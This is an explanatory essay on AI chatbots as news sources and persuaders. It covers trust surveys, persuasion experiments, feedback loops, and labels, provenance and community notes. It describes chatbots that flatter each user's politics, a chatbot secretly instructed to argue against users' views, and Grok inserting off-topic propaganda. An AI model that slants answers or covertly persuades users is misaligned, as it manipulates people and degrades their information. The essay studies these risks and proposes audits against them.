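In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 10% of people used AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, according to the University of Oxford. Use ranged from 14% in South Korea to 4% in the United Kingdom, and stayed at 6% in the United States. Press Gazette reports that about a fifth of people worldwide trust the chatbots' answers, compared with 37% who trust the news. In the United Kingdom, only 6% trust the chatbots' answers.

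The institute suggests that low trust may partly explain low use. Low use may also explain low trust, since people who have never asked a chatbot about the news have little reason to trust its answers. Chatbots are more popular for news in countries where many people already find news through search engines, social media and video platforms, and less popular where people go directly to news sites. Chatbots may be replacing these other intermediaries more than newspapers.

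Newspaper readers know which newspaper they are reading, but a chatbot may combine several sites into one fluent answer, so its users depend on its choice of sources as well as on the sources themselves. A propagandist can reach these users just by publishing pages that chatbots are likely to find and repeat. Marketers call the general technique generative engine optimisation, and some observers worry about its use in politics.

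The company that runs a chatbot can also change what the chatbot tells all its users. In May 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, as Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recount in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Users noticed because the claims had nothing to do with their questions, but they might have missed a slant in answers to questions about South Africa.

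### Could both sides accept an AI as a referee?

Some social media users already call on chatbots during political arguments. The experiments described earlier suggest that chatbots could help settle them, since correct fact-checks by an AI helped both liberals and conservatives. But a warning about bias made an AI less persuasive, so people may stop trusting chatbots in this role once politicians start attacking them. Politicians have a motive to do so, as American party leaders did to discredit the mainstream press.

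If supporters of both parties trust the same chatbot, that does not show it is neutral, because it might lean towards whatever each user already thinks. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang's formula, trust = α + (b × β ÷ a), shows why people might like such a chatbot.

Suppose a conservative and a liberal both reason with an accuracy (a) of 0.2, but the conservative has a bias (b) of 0.08 and the liberal has a bias of −0.08. A neutral chatbot has an accuracy (α) of 0.8 and no bias. An agreeable chatbot has an accuracy of 0.7, and its answers have a bias (β) of 0.5 for conservatives and −0.5 for liberals.

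| User | Trust in neutral chatbot | Trust in agreeable chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.8 | 0.7 + (0.08 × 0.5 ÷ 0.2) = 0.9 |
| Liberal | 0.8 | 0.7 + (−0.08 × −0.5 ÷ 0.2) = 0.9 |

Both parties prefer the worse chatbot, so a survey would show that both trust it, even though it gives them different answers to the same questions. To find out whether a chatbot is fair, researchers have to compare the answers it gives different people and check them against the truth where it is known.

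This would resemble relying on an in-group, but no group would be involved. Each user would hear their own side's view from a source that seemed neutral.

### How persuasive AI can be

Political campaigners have always needed people to persuade others, and good persuaders are scarce. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations. In the first three of their four experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI arguing for it, and rated it again.

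The human persuaders competed for cash prizes. The debaters included four world champions, chose the topics themselves, and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. Most of them later returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
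|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

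The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. It replied almost instantly with about 300 words, whereas the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters. The slower AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and across all the groups, those that made more claims changed more minds.

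Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people who had heard more false claims were hardly more likely to suspect that their partner had made things up. In that respect, the conversations resembled a degraded information environment. Participants couldn't look up 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, so even those inclined to check had little chance to.

But the participants did not fall back on group loyalty either. Among those who at first opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. As in the AI conversations about conspiracy theories, a source that belonged to no party and offered many apparent facts could change people's minds, whether or not the facts were right.

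Most of the AI's effect on opinions wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI also had no detectable effect on a new decision about donating, made four and a half months after the first.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

People in these experiments were paid to discuss a policy. To study people using a chatbot for their own purposes, Velez and colleagues built one and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. For the next eight weeks, it was to do this only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used the ordinary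 chatbot, then had one conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance. The effect on a more sensitive scale that combined three questions was small but probably real, at 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points and the scale by 0.36 standard deviations.

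The covert chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, even though the researchers had deliberately chosen a policy that touches on work and money. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations. After five weeks, two thirds of participants in the covert group had never encountered basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page. Even then, 40% never encountered it.

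The rarity of the covert arguments was only part of the reason for their small effect. People whose earlier conversations had given the chatbot more openings encountered these arguments more than twice as often as others, but their opinions changed no more. The chatbot's remarks on the policy were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 when it argued openly.

Timing may account for some of the gap, but it doesn't explain all of it. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect straight after it, while some participants had last heard a covert argument weeks before the final survey. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that the 21 points would have shrunk a great deal within a few months. But even among people who had an opening for a covert argument within a day of the survey, the effect was 0.10 standard deviations, less than a third of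 the open conversation's.

Participants in the covert group were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. If people react the same way outside an experiment, a company that pushed users harder would risk losing customers. But a company could also train a model to be persuasive rather than just instruct it to be, which Velez and colleagues did not test.

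### Feedback loops

A small change in people's sources could still have large effects if it made the next change easier, and Forethought argues that this is likely. People with good information and good reasoning tools can recognise better ones, so they tend to improve further, while people with bad information find it harder to see what is wrong with it. Some cults, for instance, make members cut off relatives who question the group, which removes the people most likely to correct them.

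AI adds its own feedback loops. Developers train new models partly on internet text, and older models write a growing share of that text, so errors can pass from one generation of models to the next. The first AI systems people use also shape what they expect, and therefore what companies can sell. For example, people who get used to flattery may find an honest system unpleasant.

In the past, two things limited such loops. Spreading propaganda took many willing helpers, and people who noticed they were being misled had time to develop new ways of judging claims. Forethought thinks AI weakens both limits, because it can replace the helpers and change the information environment faster than people and institutions can adapt.

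The argument depends on whether the loop widens the gap in people's collective understanding faster than their efforts to adapt close it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that understanding is 2 points below its normal level. Each year the loop adds 30% to that gap and adaptation removes 40%, so the gap shrinks by a tenth a year and is down to 0.7 points after ten years. If AI strengthens the loop to 50% and nothing else changes, the gap grows by a tenth a year and reaches 5.2 points. If understanding instead starts 2 points above normal, after ten years it is 0.7 points above normal in the first case and 5.2 points above in the second.

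Whether things escalate therefore depends on which of the two forces is stronger, and Forethought doesn't estimate either. It says the outcome could be much better or much worse than anything in history. In its good scenario, people can easily trace where any claim came from, so they no longer gain by lying. In its bad scenario, people withdraw into bubbles in which an AI filters nearly everything they see.

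Some writers fear an "epistemic collapse", in which people lose any shared way of deciding what is true. They worry that AI could overturn basic beliefs faster than people can adjust, leaving some to accept every new claim and others to reject them all. One reply is that people soon discover mistakes with immediate consequences, such as driving on the wrong side of the road, while wild beliefs about something like the age of the Earth do little harm. This offers little reassurance about subjects like climate change, where mistakes matter but the consequences are slower to appear.

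### Whether the fears are overblown

In 2023, the communication researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay and the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown, mainly because demand for misinformation was limited. The internet already contained far more false stories than anyone could read, and most people read few of them. The minority who read many were usually looking for them and found them easily. The researchers therefore expected that even a thousand times as many false stories would not attract many new readers.

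Demand is indeed low, as only a tiny share of web visits went to untrustworthy outlets during the pandemic. Velez and colleagues' experiment supports the argument in a new setting. Their chatbot was ready to persuade people, but those people mostly wanted to talk about something else. They also cite an analysis by the AI company Anthropic, which found that about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, were about elections or voting. In about one in 10,000 conversations, the user asked for advice on how to vote.

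Hackenburg and colleagues have recently shown that AI can be much more persuasive than the articles and advertisements earlier researchers had in mind, which is a reason not to be complacent. By September 2026, Simon himself was calling AI "a worryingly-good persuader", though he advised against panic.

The argument about demand also assumes that people know what they are choosing. Dibia cites a study of 14,419 self-published novels in which books containing a lot of AI-written text sold well and reached top places in the rankings, though buyers weren't told about the AI. These sales show that people can end up buying AI content they never asked for, although a novel is not misinformation.

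Demand for false stories matters even less to the liar's dividend. A politician can benefit from public awareness of deepfakes by dismissing a real video as fake, even if nobody in the audience has ever watched a deepfake. Similarly, readers can wrongly accuse an author of using AI even if they have never read AI-generated text.

Small effects can also matter if they reach enough people. If 1% of voters discussed an issue with a chatbot and 21% of them changed their minds, the total vote would shift by 0.21 points. A covert effect of 1 point on all voters would shift it almost five times as much. Such an effect would be enough to decide some elections, but Velez and colleagues' result does not show that it exists outside their experiment.

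The evidence so far therefore supports Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument better for false articles than for conversations with chatbots, which were still new when they wrote. Their argument will weaken if people ask chatbots about politics more often, because those people will be starting the conversations that could persuade them.

### Labels on AI content

Governments and companies have proposed several ways to help people cope with AI-generated content. To be useful, a proposal should improve people's discernment, not just make them more suspicious.

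A watermark is a hidden signal that an AI system puts into its text, pictures or sound so that software can recognise the output. Platforms can use it to attach a visible label such as "AI-generated". Germani and Spitale think watermarks are useful for finding networks of automated accounts, but object to using them to label individual works. People can remove a watermark by paraphrasing a text or altering an image, or forge one to discredit a genuine photograph. Some AI models don't add watermarks.

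Their deeper objection is that a label shows how a work was made but not whether it is true. A scientist who uses AI to tidy up an accurate paper might get a label, while a liar who writes without AI would not. Readers may also start to assume that anything without a label is real.

Suppose 1,000 pictures are circulating on an online platform: 800 real photographs, 100 harmless AI illustrations and 100 AI images meant to deceive. The platform labels 80 of the illustrations as AI-made because honest illustrators leave the watermark in place, but it labels only 20 of the deceptive images because forgers remove it.

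The table compares this with a scheme in which news organisations digitally sign 300 of the real photographs and nobody forges a signature. All the numbers are invented.

| Measure | Share of marked pictures that deceive | Share of unmarked pictures that deceive |
|---|---|---|
| None | No marked pictures | 10% |
| AI label | 20% | 9% |
| Signature on real photographs | 0% | 14% |

Labelling pictures as AI-generated does little good here. Four out of five labelled pictures are harmless, and an unlabelled picture is almost as likely to deceive as before. Labels would work better if forgers could not remove the watermark, but illustrators and forgers would still get the same label.

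Toff and Simon found experimentally that labelling news as AI-generated can lower trust in the news organisation that honestly applies the label. Yet Hackenburg and colleagues report that research has not found that such labels make a message less persuasive. Labels may therefore reduce trust in honest publishers without protecting readers from dishonest arguments.

### Records of where content came from

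The signatures in the table are a simple kind of provenance record. A camera or a newsroom attaches a signed record to a picture, and software can later check who signed it and whether anyone has changed the picture since. Because such records are hard to fake, Forethought expects them to favour honest people. The records work like the garages' certificate in the first section.

In the example, readers can safely accept the signed photographs, which improves their discernment. But the other 500 real photographs now look more suspicious, because the unsigned pictures include all the fakes. A bystander who films a policeman beating a protester may not have a camera that signs its recordings, and the police could cite the missing signature to cast doubt on the video. Provenance records could therefore increase the liar's dividend for amateur footage while reducing it for professional work.

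A signature also can't confirm that a picture's caption is accurate. A genuine photograph of an old riot, for example, might circulate as evidence of a new one. The record would help a reader who looks at the date, but most people don't look very far, as Panizza and colleagues' participants showed. The record would probably help more if platforms checked it automatically and warned readers when the date didn't match the caption.

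### Notes by other readers

The social network X lets users write notes correcting misleading posts. To decide which notes to show, it looks for agreement among people who have usually disagreed in the past. Suppose, as a simplified example of how this differs from an ordinary vote, that 80 left-wing and 20 right-wing users rate two notes.

| Note | Left-wing users who find it helpful | Right-wing users who find it helpful | All users | Lower of the two groups |
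|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 of 80 (95%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 78% | 10% |
| B | 60 of 80 (75%) | 15 of 20 (75%) | 75% | 75% |

Note A would win a vote because most of the raters are left-wing. A system that looks for agreement between the groups would show note B. Readers on either side then know that some people who share their politics found the correction helpful, which should make it harder to dismiss as an attack by the other side. Berinsky's finding that people accept corrections from unlikely sources supports this expectation.

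Like fact-checks, notes deal with particular claims, so they should give readers little reason to doubt everything else. However, Hoes and colleagues' Polish results are a reason for caution.

The method needs some agreement to begin with. If the two sides accept different evidence, no note will satisfy both, so readers will see no notes on the questions that divide them most. They may then assume that a post without a note is accurate. AI also makes it easier to run accounts that pose as members of both sides and approve each other's notes.

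Forethought suggests extending the idea to the whole internet and letting readers look up how often any person or organisation has been right. These records would give people feedback they usually lack. In *Facts Over Partisanship*, such feedback reduced party bias. Readers would still have to trust whoever kept the records, and many political claims have no agreed answer to check them against.

Chatbots make one kind of checking easier, because an outsider can put the same question to a chatbot every week, or pose as users with different politics, and compare the answers. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot has to write something to persuade people, so independent auditors could catch a company that had changed the chatbot's instructions to favour one side.
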